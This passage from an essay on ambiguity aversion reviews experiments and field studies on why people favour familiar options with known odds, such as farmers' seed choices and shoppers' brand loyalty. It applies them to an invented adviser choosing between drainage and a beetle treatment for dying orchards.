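Ambiguity aversion makes stopping more likely. The next table applies the smooth rule to the hundred orchards, with utility equal to the proportion saved. It shows how probable the better model must be for the adviser to treat all the orchards at once, and how probable it must be for her to adopt the trial plan.

| Ambiguity aversion (*a*) | Treat all hundred at once | Treat ten first |
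|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| maxmin | never | never |

An adviser who gives the better model a probability of 0.6 and whose *a* is 10 won't switch outright, but she should be glad to run the trial. The last column assumes she will carry out the plan. If her *a* is 20, she will want to start the trial, but after exactly eight successes she will prefer to go back to draining. She can deal with this by announcing in advance what result will count as success.

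The maxmin adviser refuses the trial however many orchards are still to come. If the true rate is 0.40, any plan that treats even one orchard saves fewer on average than draining them all, so its worst case is below the 60 orchards that draining saves in every case. This argument works for any trial and any degree of patience, provided that the new treatment does worse than the old one under at least one of her models and that she judges whole plans by their worst case.

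Less extreme attitudes to ambiguity are harder to generalise about. Battigalli and colleagues conjectured in 2015 that ambiguity-averse people stop experimenting sooner because they tend to avoid the options worth trying. In a 2019 paper that studies active experimentation directly, Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues argue that ambiguity aversion tends to stifle experiments and makes people more likely to end up in "certainty traps", inferior options with known odds. There is some experimental support for a link. In *Learning-by-Doing in an Ambiguous Environment*, people's measured attitudes to ambiguity, but not to risk, predicted how they behaved in a separate game where they had to choose between exploring and using what they had already found.

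### Trials and borrowed evidence

A small trial works because it limits the loss. In the bad case, treating ten orchards would lose about two that drainage would have saved. But the growers of those ten orchards bear the loss, while most of the benefit goes to others. A grower with one orchard has nowhere else to use what she learns, so patience gives her no reason to volunteer. The county could promise to compensate her if her treated trees die. She would then have little reason to fear the unknown odds, and the county would get the evidence.

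If the adviser could have arranged such a trial and did not, her case for drainage weakens over time. In the first year she can fairly say that nobody knows how well the beetle treatment works. After ten years, this is still unknown because nobody has tested it. The first premise of Ellsberg's argument, that the familiar odds are better known, is still true, but she is partly responsible because she did not arrange the trial.

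Evidence from elsewhere can persuade even an adviser who would never have paid for a trial. If a neighbouring county treats a hundred orchards, saves seventy and publishes every result, a maxmin adviser will switch, provided she adopts the narrower range those results support. She has to let the evidence change which models she takes seriously, not only how likely she thinks each one is. *Learning Under Ambiguity* proposes a theory of this kind, in which people's confidence changes along with their beliefs. It criticises the standard Bayesian account for assuming that people are implausibly ambitious about what they can learn in complicated environments.

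Formenti proves more generally that if people get more informative feedback, every pattern of play that is self-confirming afterwards was already self-confirming before. Better feedback can therefore eliminate traps but never create them, even for people who fear that all their models are wrong.

Sharing results does not help if every grower is draining, because nobody has results from the beetle treatment to share. Someone has to try it first. That might be a grower who is unusually optimistic about the treatment, who minds ambiguity less than her neighbours, or for whom the familiar option does not work, perhaps because her ground is too rocky to dig drains. Results from rocky ground will be useful to the other growers only if the treatment works much the same way there as on their soil, and an adviser who suspects that it does not still needs a trial of her own.

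People can often test some of a new explanatory framework's claims while still acting on the old one, which gives it an advantage over a new option. An adviser whose growers all drain their orchards can still cut open the trees that die and look for beetle tunnels and fungus. If she repeatedly finds neither, she has good reason to doubt the beetle account. If she finds both in nearly every dead tree and hardly ever in healthy ones, she has good evidence for it without treating any orchards. She still won't know how often the treatment saves trees, but she can judge much better whether a trial is worth running.

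## Familiarity, competence and ownership

An adviser who has recommended drainage for twenty years has records from several thousand orchards. She also understands soil much better than insects, and her growers already drain their land. Any of these facts could make her reluctant to switch to the beetle treatment, and her recommendation alone would not show which one did. Ellsberg's argument relies only on the records. Psychologists and economists have used bets to separate the effect of known odds from the effects of expertise and ownership, and have found that people care about expertise and ownership even when neither makes the odds any clearer.

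### Betting on what one knows

In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) proposed the *competence hypothesis*, under which a person who thinks two bets equally likely to win prefers the one in a field where she feels knowledgeable. That feeling depends on how much she knows compared with how much anyone could know.

In their first experiment, 55 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as history and sport, each with four possible answers, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then chose between betting on their answer and playing a lottery with the same chance of winning. A student who was 75 per cent sure, for example, could bet on being right or draw from a bag in which 75 of the 100 chips won. Students could not know exactly how likely they were to be right, so if they were averse to ambiguity, they should have chosen the lottery at every level of confidence.

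| Stated confidence | Paid students who bet on their answer | Unpaid students who bet on their answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Between 50 and 75% | 42% | 43% |
| 75% or more | 55% | 69% |

Students who were confident in their answers mostly chose to bet on them rather than on a lottery. When Heath and Tversky repeated the experiment with slightly better lotteries, students who were 75 per cent confident still bet on their own answers in 70 per cent of choices.

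Students may simply have liked bets with a high chance of winning, so Heath and Tversky ran another experiment to separate confidence from knowledge. They asked 108 students open questions about the future, such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture. Even a well-informed guess at such questions is probably wrong. When students gave their guess less than an even chance, those answering in fields they said they knew well preferred betting on it to a lottery with the same odds in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent in other fields.

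This preference can lead people to choose worse bets. Heath and Tversky studied 23 students who knew a lot about football and little about politics, or the reverse. The students ranked bets on their predictions in both fields and a lottery, all with the same stated chance of winning. They liked the bets in their strong field best and those in their weak field least. But they were most overconfident in their strong field, where their bets would have won 60 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the lotteries, so by preferring those bets they gave up about one win in eight.

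The last experiment used no stated probabilities. Sixty-eight students priced bets that paid $15 if a statement was true. Some statements were about familiar things, such as the distance from New York to San Francisco, and others about unfamiliar ones, such as the distance from Beijing to Bangkok. Other students priced a bet on the opposite of each statement, so a belief that a distance was long could not raise the average across both bets. The average price was $7.12 for familiar bets, $5.96 for unfamiliar ones and $7.00 for a coin toss with the same prize. Unknown odds therefore lowered the price by about 15 per cent compared with the coin toss, but only when the students felt ignorant of the subject.

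Heath and Tversky explain this in terms of credit and blame. A football expert can take credit for winning a bet on a match and call a loss an upset. Someone who knows nothing about football gets no credit for a lucky guess and looks foolish after a bad one. They also asked 184 people whether they would rather guess which way a randomly chosen share would move tomorrow or which way it had moved yesterday, without looking it up. Both are equally hard to guess, but 67 per cent preferred tomorrow's move, which nobody else could already know.

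*Ability, chance, and ambiguity aversion* (Klein, Cerully and colleagues, 2010) used games of skill that differed in ambiguity to test whether competence is all that matters, so that people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn only because it makes them feel ignorant. The researchers gave 153 students ten knowledge tests, followed by invented scores that averaged 60 per cent. The students then chose between a game of chance, which they had somewhere between a 48 and a 73 per cent chance of winning, and two quizzes. The balanced quiz took one question from each test, while the random quiz took questions at random, so that most might come from a student's worst subject. Of the students, 24 chose the game of chance, 89 the balanced quiz and 40 the random quiz.

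Most students preferred skill to chance, and among games of skill they preferred the more predictable one. But the experimenters had told them that their chances in the balanced quiz were high, which may have made it look better as well as clearer. Another experiment, with 250 students, had a cleaner comparison. To win a game of skill, players had to beat either the average score of all earlier participants or the score of one unknown person. The average was more predictable, and 109 students chose to play against it, while 48 chose the single person and 93 chose a game of chance. This gives little evidence about whether students prefer skill to chance, since students choosing at random among the three games would have picked a game of skill even more often. But it does suggest that people who feel competent can still dislike ambiguity.

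The competence hypothesis predicts that a soil specialist will favour drainage even if its odds are as uncertain as those of the beetle treatment, and that an entomologist who read the same reports would lean towards the beetle treatment. If ambiguity aversion alone explained their choices, both would favour whichever treatment had the better records.

### Judging each option alone

Most experiments on ambiguity show people a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds together. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, suggested that the comparison itself causes the aversion, because it draws attention to what people don't know. In one of their studies, described by Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005) in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, they asked 141 Stanford students how much they would pay for a chance to win $100 by drawing a chip of a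 particular colour from a bag. One group priced bets on a bag with 50 chips of each colour and on a bag with an unknown mixture. Two other groups each priced only one of the bets.

| How students priced the bets | Known bag | Unknown bag |
|---|---|---|
| Both together | $24.34 | $14.85 |
| One alone | $17.94 | $18.42 |

Students who saw both bags priced the unknown one 39 per cent lower. Among those who saw only one, the difference disappeared.

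Later experiments have not always reproduced this. Chow and Sarin (2001) found that the difference shrank but did not vanish when people judged the bets separately. Arlo-Costa and Helzner found a large difference without any comparison. They asked 97 students at Carnegie Mellon University to price bets with a $55 prize, and looked at the first bet each student saw. Two groups priced the known bag at $15.33 and $13.65 on average, and two others priced the unknown bag at $5.42 and $6.40. The gap is too wide to dismiss, although differences between classes may have affected these figures, because whole classes received the same questionnaire.

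Fox and Tversky had acknowledged that someone who sees only the unknown bag may imagine a half-and-half bag, especially if she has seen Ellsberg's problem before. That would reconcile the results, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any aversion that remains when people judge the bags separately can be attributed to a comparison they made in their heads.

Ambiguity aversion also seems to depend on comparison with better-informed people. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, review a study in which people paid more to bet on which of two apples had more seeds if nobody had yet cut the apples open than if someone had already counted the seeds. In other studies they review, ambiguity aversion was stronger when observers were present, and it shrank or disappeared when the observers could not tell which result the person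 wanted. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, reports that subjects even preferred the ambiguous bet when nobody else knew the odds either.

Fox and colleagues conclude that people dislike betting when they don't know facts that someone could know, and mind much less if luck also affects the outcome. In their example, an urn holds three balls, each red or black. One bet wins if a ball drawn at random is red, and another wins if most of the balls are red. Someone who considers the colours equally likely should think both bets have an even chance. Yet in their experiments, people who avoided ambiguity tended to prefer the single draw, which a person can still win by luck after betting on the rarer colour.

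That difference might make an adviser happier to try a treatment than to endorse the theory behind it. The survival of one treated orchard depends partly on the weather, so she can blame bad luck if it dies. But somebody may establish next year whether beetles carry the fungus, and if she has publicly backed the wrong account, she cannot blame luck.

If Fox and Tversky are right, a young adviser who learned only the beetle account would not judge it less favorably for being new, but an adviser trained on soil would, because she can always compare it with the drainage account. Comparison does not always help the familiar framework, however. If the records supporting the drainage account were poor, it would look worse beside a new rival with thousands of well-documented cases.

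### Keeping an ambiguous bet

An adviser may also stay with drainage simply because it is the current treatment. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, found that people stick disproportionately with whatever they already have or do, and thought this might help explain how science advances. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the 1988 paper's hypothetical choices with two samples of just over 300 Americans. In one of these choices, people divided a road-safety budget between cars and highways. Every division was more popular when the question described it as the current one. The bias also appeared for investments and jobs, but not consistently for the colour of a new car.

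Nobody had better information about the current budget than about the alternatives, so a preference for known odds cannot easily explain that result. Xiao and colleagues discuss many other possible causes, including the cost of changing, a fear of regret, and *loss aversion*, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They suggest that the car colour was an exception because changing it costs almost nothing and the buyer knows exactly what she will get. People considering a new job may imagine that they know their present workplace better, in which case some of what looks like status quo bias would be ambiguity aversion.

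One way to separate the two is to make the status quo the ambiguous option. In *Ambiguity Seeking as a Result of the Status Quo Bias*, Roca, Hogarth and Maule gave business students at Leeds a ticket for a bet with unknown odds and offered to exchange it for a similar bet with known odds. Other students chose between the same kinds of bet without owning either. The first experiment had 180 participants and imaginary prizes. The second had 78 participants and the third, which described the bets as investments, had 86, and some participants in each played for real money. The table shows how often people ended up with the ambiguous bet.

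| Starting position | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned neither bet | 39% | 43% | 35% |
| Received the ambiguous bet | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| Received it and chose a winning colour | 75% | not tested | not tested |
| Picked it from three ambiguous bets | not tested | 71% | 59% |

In the first experiment, most students avoided the ambiguous bet when they had no ticket but kept it when they already had a ticket for it. The effect was stronger when they had made some choice themselves. In the later experiments, simply receiving the ticket made no statistically significant difference, though those groups had only 16 and 17 students.

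Some of these students may have had no preference, but the experimenters did not let them say so. An indifferent student may as well keep the bet she has. If 40 per cent of students were indifferent, and the indifferent students without a ticket split evenly between the bets, that alone would produce the rise from 39 to 59 per cent. The rise to 75 per cent would require about 72 per cent to be indifferent, which is hard to believe for bets so close to Ellsberg's.

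Roca and colleagues suggest that regret explains the difference. Someone who has picked red, swapped her ticket and then seen a red ball come out of the original urn will feel worse than someone who kept a losing ticket. Competence does not explain the difference, because drawing balls from an urn takes no skill, and comparison does not explain it either, because everyone saw both bets before deciding.

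These results contradict ambiguity aversion as an explanation of attachment. A person who only disliked unknown odds would have been glad to exchange. The beetle adviser in the next county is in the same position as the ticket holders, because her growers already use the less tested treatment. The ticket holders' behaviour suggests she would be slow to return to drainage.

### Four combinations of known and unknown odds

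Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, a University of Haifa working paper, varied the ambiguity of the current option and of the alternative separately. They showed 143 New York University students a bet that paid $10 if a white chip came out of a bag and $4 if a black one did. In the first part, the students chose between this bet and each of 15 others, such as one that paid $12 or $2. In the second part, they were given the original bet and decided whether to exchange it for each of the same 15.

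A known bag held 50 chips of each colour. The experimenters filled an unknown bag according to the last two decimals of a stock index at the end of the session, so they could not rig it. Each student faced only one of the four combinations. The last column shows how many more times out of 15, on average, students chose the $10 or $4 bet once they owned it.

| Odds of the bet they owned | Odds of the alternatives | Students | Extra choices of their own bet |
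|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 33 | 0.39 |
| Known | Unknown | 43 | 1.23 |
| Unknown | Known | 31 | 1.00 |
| Unknown | Unknown | 36 | 0.14 |

Only the two mixed combinations produced a statistically significant bias. In those, a student who had been indifferent between two bets wanted 5 or 6 per cent more to give up the one she now owned. When the owned bet was unknown and the alternatives were known, ownership raised the chance of keeping it by about 10 percentage points. This also fits the Leeds experiments, where the rise among students who simply received a ticket was 9 and 12 points in the second and third experiments, though it was 20 in the first.

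The samples are small, and failing to find a bias does not prove that there was none. The average of 0.39 for two known bets is compatible with a true figure as high as 1. A rough calculation from the published averages and significance levels gives a gap between mixed and matched combinations of about 0.9 choices, with a standard error of about 0.4, which is enough to take the pattern seriously but not to treat it as settled.

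Ambiguity aversion alone predicts no bias in any of the four rows, because a student who dislikes unknown odds will dislike them in both parts of the experiment, and Maltz and Romagnoli measured only the change between the parts. Loss aversion predicts a bias in every row. Bewley's inertia predicts one whenever at least one bet is ambiguous, which matches the results in three rows but not in the last. Maltz and Romagnoli show that in Ortoleva's related model, if the set of probabilities is symmetric, a person who shows the bias in the mixed cases should also show it when both bets are ambiguous.

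Maltz and Romagnoli suggest instead that people keep what they have when the options are hard to compare because they are different in kind. The revised version, *Status Quo Bias under Uncertainty* (Maltz and Romagnoli, 2017), reports the same pattern and again proposes dissimilarity as the cause. Some older evidence fits this explanation, since people show no attachment to one sum of money over another but ask more to sell a lottery ticket than they would pay to buy it. Still, Maltz and Romagnoli arrived at the idea after seeing their results, and it needs a test with options that differ in something other than ambiguity.

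When someone's familiar framework is itself ambiguous, the effect of ownership depends on how uncertain the rival is. She should have no special attachment to her own framework if the rival is equally uncertain, but she may cling to it a little more if the rival has well-established odds. Better evidence for the rival could therefore create some resistance to it, though it would probably remove more than it creates. Aydogan and colleagues found that actuaries and students discounted unknown odds by about 19 per cent, several times the 5 or 6 per cent that ownership added here.

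### How much to credit to ambiguity aversion

The explanations make the same prediction only in the usual case. The next table assumes that the new option has a slightly higher best estimate than the old one, and that the person knows more about the old option's subject.

| Explanation | Old odds known, new unknown | Old odds unknown, new known | Both unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion | stay | switch | switch |
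| Competence | stay | stay | stay |
| Loss aversion | stay | stay | stay |
| Bewley's inertia | stay | stay | stay |
| Dissimilarity | stay | stay | switch |

The "switch" for ambiguity aversion in the last column assumes that both options are equally ambiguous. When the familiar option's odds are unknown, ambiguity aversion gives no reason to keep it, and if the rival's odds are known, it gives a reason to abandon it, so any remaining attachment to the familiar option must have another source.

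When the familiar odds really are better known, the measured effects give a rough idea of how each could change the choice of treatment in the orchard. A 19 per cent discount for unknown odds would lower the value of the beetle treatment from 0.70 to 0.57, below the 0.60 for drainage. Heath and Tversky's students priced unfamiliar bets about 16 per cent below familiar ones, and that discount would lower it to 0.59, also below drainage. Ownership would lower it only to about 0.66, so being the current treatment would not be enough on its own to make drainage the preferred choice.

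Adding the 19 and the 16 per cent together would be a mistake, because part of the 19 per cent is probably due to competence and comparison. People who price an unknown deck also feel ignorant about it, and they usually have a known deck to compare it with. The experiments by Klein and colleagues and by Arlo-Costa and Helzner suggest that some aversion would remain without either effect. None of these experiments shows how much, but ambiguity aversion itself deserves credit for only part of the discount, and only where the familiar option's odds are better known.

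A survey could measure how much ambiguity aversion contributes to advisers' preference for a familiar treatment. Researchers would give advisers who use neither treatment only the figures, 60 per cent success in several thousand cases against seven successes in ten, without naming the disease or the treatments. Suppose 40 per cent of them choose the option with the longer record, and 70 per cent of drainage advisers choose drainage when they see the same figures with the names attached. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the extra 30 points come from expertise, ownership or other things the drainage advisers believe about the treatments. Ambiguity aversion explains at most the 40 per cent, because some of those advisers may doubt that seven successes in ten justify a best estimate of 0.70.

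## Established and new options outside the laboratory

Several teams of economists have used bets to measure farmers' attitudes to ambiguity and compared the results with what those farmers plant. Ellsberg thought people usually know the odds of a familiar option better. If so, ambiguity-averse farmers should be slow to adopt new crops. But they should be quick to adopt a new crop that makes the harvest easier to predict, so such crops can help researchers tell a dislike of unknown odds from a dislike of novelty.

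### New varieties in Laos, Peru and India

In 2009 a Dutch development agency and local mills began promoting non-glutinous rice, used for noodles and beer, to farmers in central Laos who mostly grew glutinous rice to eat. The mills guaranteed a price, and the extra profit was roughly $200 a hectare, about a quarter of the average annual income. Ross, Santos and Capon (2012), in *Risk, ambiguity and the adoption of new technologies*, interviewed 66 of the 69 household heads in one village. Each compared an urn of unknown composition with a series of urns whose known chance of winning fell ten percentage points at a time. The point at which farmers switched to the unknown urn showed what known chance they considered equally good.

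Ross and colleagues estimated that a farmer who treated the unknown urn like a 35 per cent chance was 7.3 percentage points less likely to grow the new rice than one who treated it like a 60 per cent chance. If she did grow it, she gave it about 10 percentage points less of her land than the other farmer did. They controlled for farm size, age, schooling, visits from agricultural advisers and three measures of risk aversion, none of which had a detectable effect.

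However, the yellow balls always won, so a farmer who simply expected many yellow balls would appear to like ambiguity. In the sample, 53 per cent appeared to like it, and people that optimistic about an urn may also be optimistic about a new crop. Also, 82 per cent of the households had already planted the rice before the interviews. A good first harvest could have made them less wary of unknown odds, rather than their being less wary having led them to plant the rice.

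Engle-Warnick, Escobal and Laszlo (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion as a Predictor of Technology Choice*, let players choose their own winning colour, which removes the first problem. They gave 160 Peruvian farmers five choices between taking a bet with unknown odds and paying about 15 US cents for the same bet at even odds. The farmers paid 2.35 times on average. Each extra payment was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of growing a modern variety of their main crop. With a standard error of 2.6 points, this is no real evidence of an effect, but it doesn't rule out a fairly large one.

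Each extra payment was also associated with a 10.5 percentage point lower chance of growing more than one variety (standard error 4.0). Risk aversion predicted neither outcome. The estimates controlled for schooling, poverty, technical assistance, and distance to credit and advice. Engle-Warnick and colleagues treated growing several varieties as a sign of willingness to try new ones, partly because farmers may mislabel their seed.

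That reading is doubtful. On the coast, 64 per cent of the farmers grew a modern variety, but only 11 per cent grew more than one variety. In the highlands, the figures were 20 and 53 per cent. *Ambiguity Aversion and Portfolio Choice in Small-Scale Peruvian Farming* (2011), the later journal version, claims in its abstract only that ambiguity-averse farmers are less likely to plant more than one variety. Even that fits maxmin a little awkwardly, because maxmin can favour splitting a field as a hedge. But a farmer who knows one variety well has little to hedge, and a second variety may only add unknown odds.

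In *Risk and Ambiguity Preferences and the Adoption of New Agricultural Technologies*, Ward and Singh (2013) asked farmers in India to choose between new and familiar rice seed. Ambiguity-averse farmers were far more likely to stay with the familiar seed, though the sample as a whole showed no significant ambiguity aversion. The new seed tolerated drought, and farmers who disliked risk and losses were more likely to choose it, according to *To take or not to take, risks in technology adoption* (2014), a summary from the International Food Policy Research Institute. Both results make sense if the seed offered protection against a bad harvest but had no record in the farmers' own fields, so its odds were unknown to them.

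### A seed that protects against unpredictable pests

Genetically modified soybeans and corn reached American farmers in 1996. The soybeans tolerate a weedkiller. Much of the corn produces a toxin that kills two insect pests, the European corn borer and the rootworm, and some of it also tolerates the weedkiller. Farmers in focus groups said they knew which of their fields would have bad weeds but could not predict corn borers. Insect-resistant corn therefore removes some of the ambiguity of growing ordinary corn.

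In an invented example, ordinary corn earns $100 an acre in a year without borers and $60 in a year with them. Resistant corn costs more and earns $90 either way. The farmer's best estimate of the chance of a borer year is 0.2, but the chance could reasonably be as high as 0.5. The table applies Ellsberg's rule, with utility proportional to money.

| Seed | Best estimate | Worst reasonable expectation | Value if ρ = ½ |
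|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $92 | $80 | $86 |
| Resistant, yield well known | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| Resistant, yield in doubt | $90 | $78 | $84 |

A farmer who trusts her best estimate completely keeps the ordinary seed. If her confidence weight is below about 0.83, she buys the resistant seed, provided she knows how well it yields. If she also doubts its yield, as in the last row, she keeps the ordinary seed.

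In *The Roles of Risk and Ambiguity in Technology Adoption*, Barham, Chavas and colleagues looked for this pattern among 191 grain farmers in Minnesota and Wisconsin. Each farmer made 11 choices between a sure $10 and a bet on a bag with equal numbers of red and black chips, then 11 more with a bag of unknown composition. The first set measured risk aversion, and the extra caution in the second measured ambiguity aversion. The answers from 123 farmers were consistent enough in both sets to use.

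Among farmers who had not yet planted modified corn, those one standard deviation more ambiguity averse were 50 per cent more likely to start in any given year. For soybeans, the increase was 13 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. The corn result stayed the same when Barham and colleagues controlled for risk aversion, which had no clear effect on corn adoption. They also controlled for farm size, education and short-term memory. If ambiguity-averse farmers simply disliked new things, they should have adopted the corn late.

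The evidence for a difference between the crops is weaker than the evidence for the corn result. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 7 per cent of the time, or 13 per cent once the model includes risk aversion. The researchers asked farmers when they first planted genetically modified corn but not whether it resisted insects, and between a fifth and a third of the modified corn in Wisconsin did not. When the researchers scored the bets in a simpler way, the corn effect had the same direction but was sometimes not statistically significant.

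Because red always won in these bets, pessimism could also explain the result. A pessimistic farmer might expect few red chips and many corn borers, and so buy resistant seed without being averse to ambiguity. Ambiguity-averse farmers might also look harder for information and so discover good seed sooner, but then they should have adopted the soybeans quickly too.

Barham and colleagues suggest that American farmers had little doubt about how the seed itself would perform, because they could consult dealers, field trials and advisers. That would put them in the second row of the table and many farmers in poorer countries in the third.

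### Fish cages and weather insurance

If ambiguity-averse people hesitate because they are unsure how a new option will perform, they should hesitate less when they can try it cheaply. In *The Effects of Risk and Ambiguity Aversion on Technology Adoption*, Crentsil, Gschwandtner and Wahhaj (2020) studied 120 fish farmers in Ghana and three technologies that reduce the risk of losing fish: a hardier breed of tilapia, floating feed and floating cages. Farmers can try the breed or the feed on a small scale, but a cage costs about $1,000, nearly half the average cost of a six-month production cycle.

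The farmers said how much they would pay for a bet on a bag with a known mixture of coloured balls and for one on a bag with an unknown mixture, choosing the winning colour themselves. Their average price for the unknown bag was 17 per cent lower, close to the discount among the actuaries and students who bet on decks of cards, though the farmers' bets were hypothetical. Ambiguity aversion had no clear effect on when farmers adopted the breed or the feed, but it delayed their adoption of the cages. Risk-averse farmers tended to adopt all three sooner, so ordinary risk aversion does not explain the delay.

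The delay also shrank as more farmers in the same village acquired cages, as expected if neighbours' results make the odds clearer. This finding is only weakly significant, and the count of neighbours is rough because the sample had about three and a half farmers per village. Crentsil and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between farmers could explain their results. Income could be one, since cages are expensive and the survey recorded home ownership and the number of rooms in a house but not income.

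Insurance is meant to reduce uncertainty, but it can also introduce unknown odds. Weather index insurance pays out according to measured weather, such as rainfall at a nearby station, rather than damage to a particular farm, so a farmer can lose a crop and receive nothing. Lwiza and Barkley (2025), in *Ambiguity aversion and the adoption of weather index-based insurance*, offered it to 291 coffee farmers in Uganda in an experiment with real payments. Of these farmers, 58 per cent were ambiguity averse. Uptake fell from round to round, particularly in that group. This is limited evidence against novelty as the obstacle, since reluctance caused by novelty should fade with practice, but a few rounds are hardly enough to make a contract familiar, and some farmers may have been reacting to disappointing payouts.

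### Established brands

Shoppers face a similar choice when an established brand competes with a rival that has better specifications. Muthukrishnan, Wathieu and Xu (2009), in *Ambiguity Aversion and the Preference for Established Brands*, call a brand established if people are more confident in their rating of its quality, even when the rating is no higher. In their first example, shoppers rated Dell and Compaq computers as equally good and equally familiar but felt surer about Dell. Of 120 shoppers, 49 chose a Dell with a smaller disk at $450 over a Compaq with a larger disk at $400.

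The main experiments used pairs of products in which the established brand had worse features. Participants also chose between bets with known and unknown odds, and those who took the known odds counted as ambiguity averse.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Chose the established brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, televisions, DVD players and computers | 148 | ambiguity averse / others | 56% / 32% |
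| Music players, with real prizes | 135 | ambiguity averse / others | 52% / 33% |
| Brand choice straight after the bet or half an hour later | 190 | ambiguity averse, straight after / later | 77% / 51% |
| Experimenter to count the unknown box in public | 153 | public count / no count | 65% / 44% |

Risk aversion does not explain the result in the first row. Muthukrishnan and colleagues split the sample by whether people had preferred a sure $50 to an even chance of $150, and the gap was 60 against 31 per cent in one group and 53 against 32 in the other. They found no clear link for rice, noodles, pens or sports shoes. They suggest that people buy food and pens often enough to feel competent whatever the brand.

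The last two rows show more than correlations because the researchers manipulated the conditions. People preferred the established brand more strongly if they had just thought about unknown odds or expected others to see what was in the box. The second finding matters for advisers, who usually make their recommendations in public.

In another experiment, with 120 participants, some products had a 5 per cent chance of needing repair in the first year and others had a chance of "2% to 8%". People chose the established brand in 68 of 162 cases with the exact figure and in 100 of 162 with the range. Both brands in a pair had the same range, so on the stated figures alone, maxmin gives no reason to switch brands when a range replaces the exact figure. Perhaps people assumed that the established brand would be nearer 2 per cent, and so used the name as evidence.

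The same suspicion applies to the other experiments. The researchers matched the brands' average ratings in a separate group of 72 people, but an individual ambiguity-averse shopper may still have thought Sony better than Toshiba. Some of the significance tests also treat one person's four choices as if they came from four people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

### From products to explanatory frameworks

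None of the farm studies assigned people their attitudes to ambiguity, so something else that varies with those attitudes, such as confidence or access to advice, could explain the results. In *Underconfidence and the low-experimentation trap*, Tyack, Arouna and colleagues (2025) found that misplaced confidence strongly predicts willingness to experiment with drought-resistant varieties among 1,957 West African farmers. In the Laotian village, one extra visit from an agricultural adviser was associated with as large a difference in the chance of adoption as that between the two farmers described earlier, though advisers may have more often visited people who were already growing the new rice.

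Experiments can hold cost and access fixed and change only what people know about the odds. In *Weather uncertainty and demand for information in technology adoption*, Visser, Mulwa and colleagues (2025) had rural households in Namibia choose farming technologies under known and unknown chances of good weather. *Ambiguity and technology adoption under index insurance* (2025) argues for such experiments on the grounds that trials in real villages cannot set the level of ambiguity precisely. Its experiment suggests that ambiguity may limit how much index insurance encourages farmers to adopt new technology.

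Even a perfect study of seed choice would be incomplete evidence about explanatory frameworks, because a farmer can buy insect-resistant corn without changing her mind about what eats corn. Similarly, the households in Laos already knew how to grow rice, and buying a Toshiba doesn't require a new theory of electronics. These people were choosing between options within one framework. The apple adviser who adopts the beetle treatment, however, may also have to give up her explanation of why the trees die, along with her way of diagnosing sick orchards and deciding what to inspect next.

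Changing frameworks may be more like buying a fish cage than trying a bag of feed, because it requires a large commitment that can't be divided into small trials. The adviser can treat just ten orchards for beetles, but she has to learn enough about insects to recognise the disease before she can treat any. If ambiguity aversion matters because of such commitments, it could matter more for frameworks than for seed. So far, the evidence that it does matter for this reason comes from one technology and 120 farmers.

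The corn result suggests that ambiguity aversion may sometimes favor a new framework, a possibility that Ellsberg's argument for familiar strategies leaves out. Suppose drained orchards do well in most years but many die in others, and the soil account cannot be used to predict which years will be bad. If the beetle account ties the bad years to the number of beetles in spring, which anyone can count, it makes the results of drainage itself easier to predict. An ambiguity-averse adviser would then have a reason to adopt the new framework, even if she kept draining in years with few beetles.

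## Relying on a framework and believing it

An adviser who drains orchards but counts beetles each spring to predict which of them will die is using the old treatment while explaining the disease with the new framework. This is consistent because ambiguity aversion is an attitude to options, and rules such as Ellsberg's or maxmin don't rank hypotheses by how likely they are to be true. Ellsberg's argument for familiar strategies may allow her to go on draining, but it gives her no reason to think that waterlogging kills the trees.

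### Three attitudes to a framework

The textbook chapter *Scientific Method* distinguishes three attitudes a community can take to a theory. People accept a theory if they consider it the best available description of its object, use it if they consider it an adequate practical tool, and pursue it if they think it worth developing. Engineers use Newton's mechanics to design bridges, for example, although physicists accept general relativity as the better description of gravity.

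An individual can also combine these attitudes. Suppose the adviser has cut open dead trees and found beetle tunnels in most of them, and now thinks there is a 0.8 probability that beetles spread the disease. If they do, she thinks there is a 0.75 chance that the spray reaches them under the bark. The treatment saves 90 per cent of orchards if beetles are the cause and the spray reaches them, and 40 per cent otherwise. The first case has a probability of 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, so her best estimate for the treatment is again 0.70.

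With a confidence weight of ½, she values the treatment at 0.55 under Ellsberg's rule, so she recommends drainage, which she values at 0.60. She relies on the old framework's treatment even though she thinks the new framework's central claim is four times as likely to be true as false. She may also pay for research on the beetle account, just as an ambiguity-averse adviser may refuse to switch outright but gladly run a small trial.

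Belief and reliance can also differ without ambiguity aversion. If she thought the spray had only a 1 in 4 chance of reaching the beetles, her best estimate would fall to 0.50, and maximising expected utility would lead her to recommend drainage. An observer could not tell from her recommendation alone what she thinks kills the trees.

### Stated disbelief and bets

Hanbin Go and Britt Anderson compared belief and choice directly in *What I Disbelieve*. They used the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory, in which a person gives a proposition rank 0 if she does not disbelieve it, a higher whole number the more she disbelieves it, and infinity if she thinks it impossible. According to the theory, nobody should disbelieve both a proposition and its negation. Someone who avoids betting on either colour in Ellsberg's unknown urn would break this rule if avoiding a bet meant disbelieving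 that it would win.

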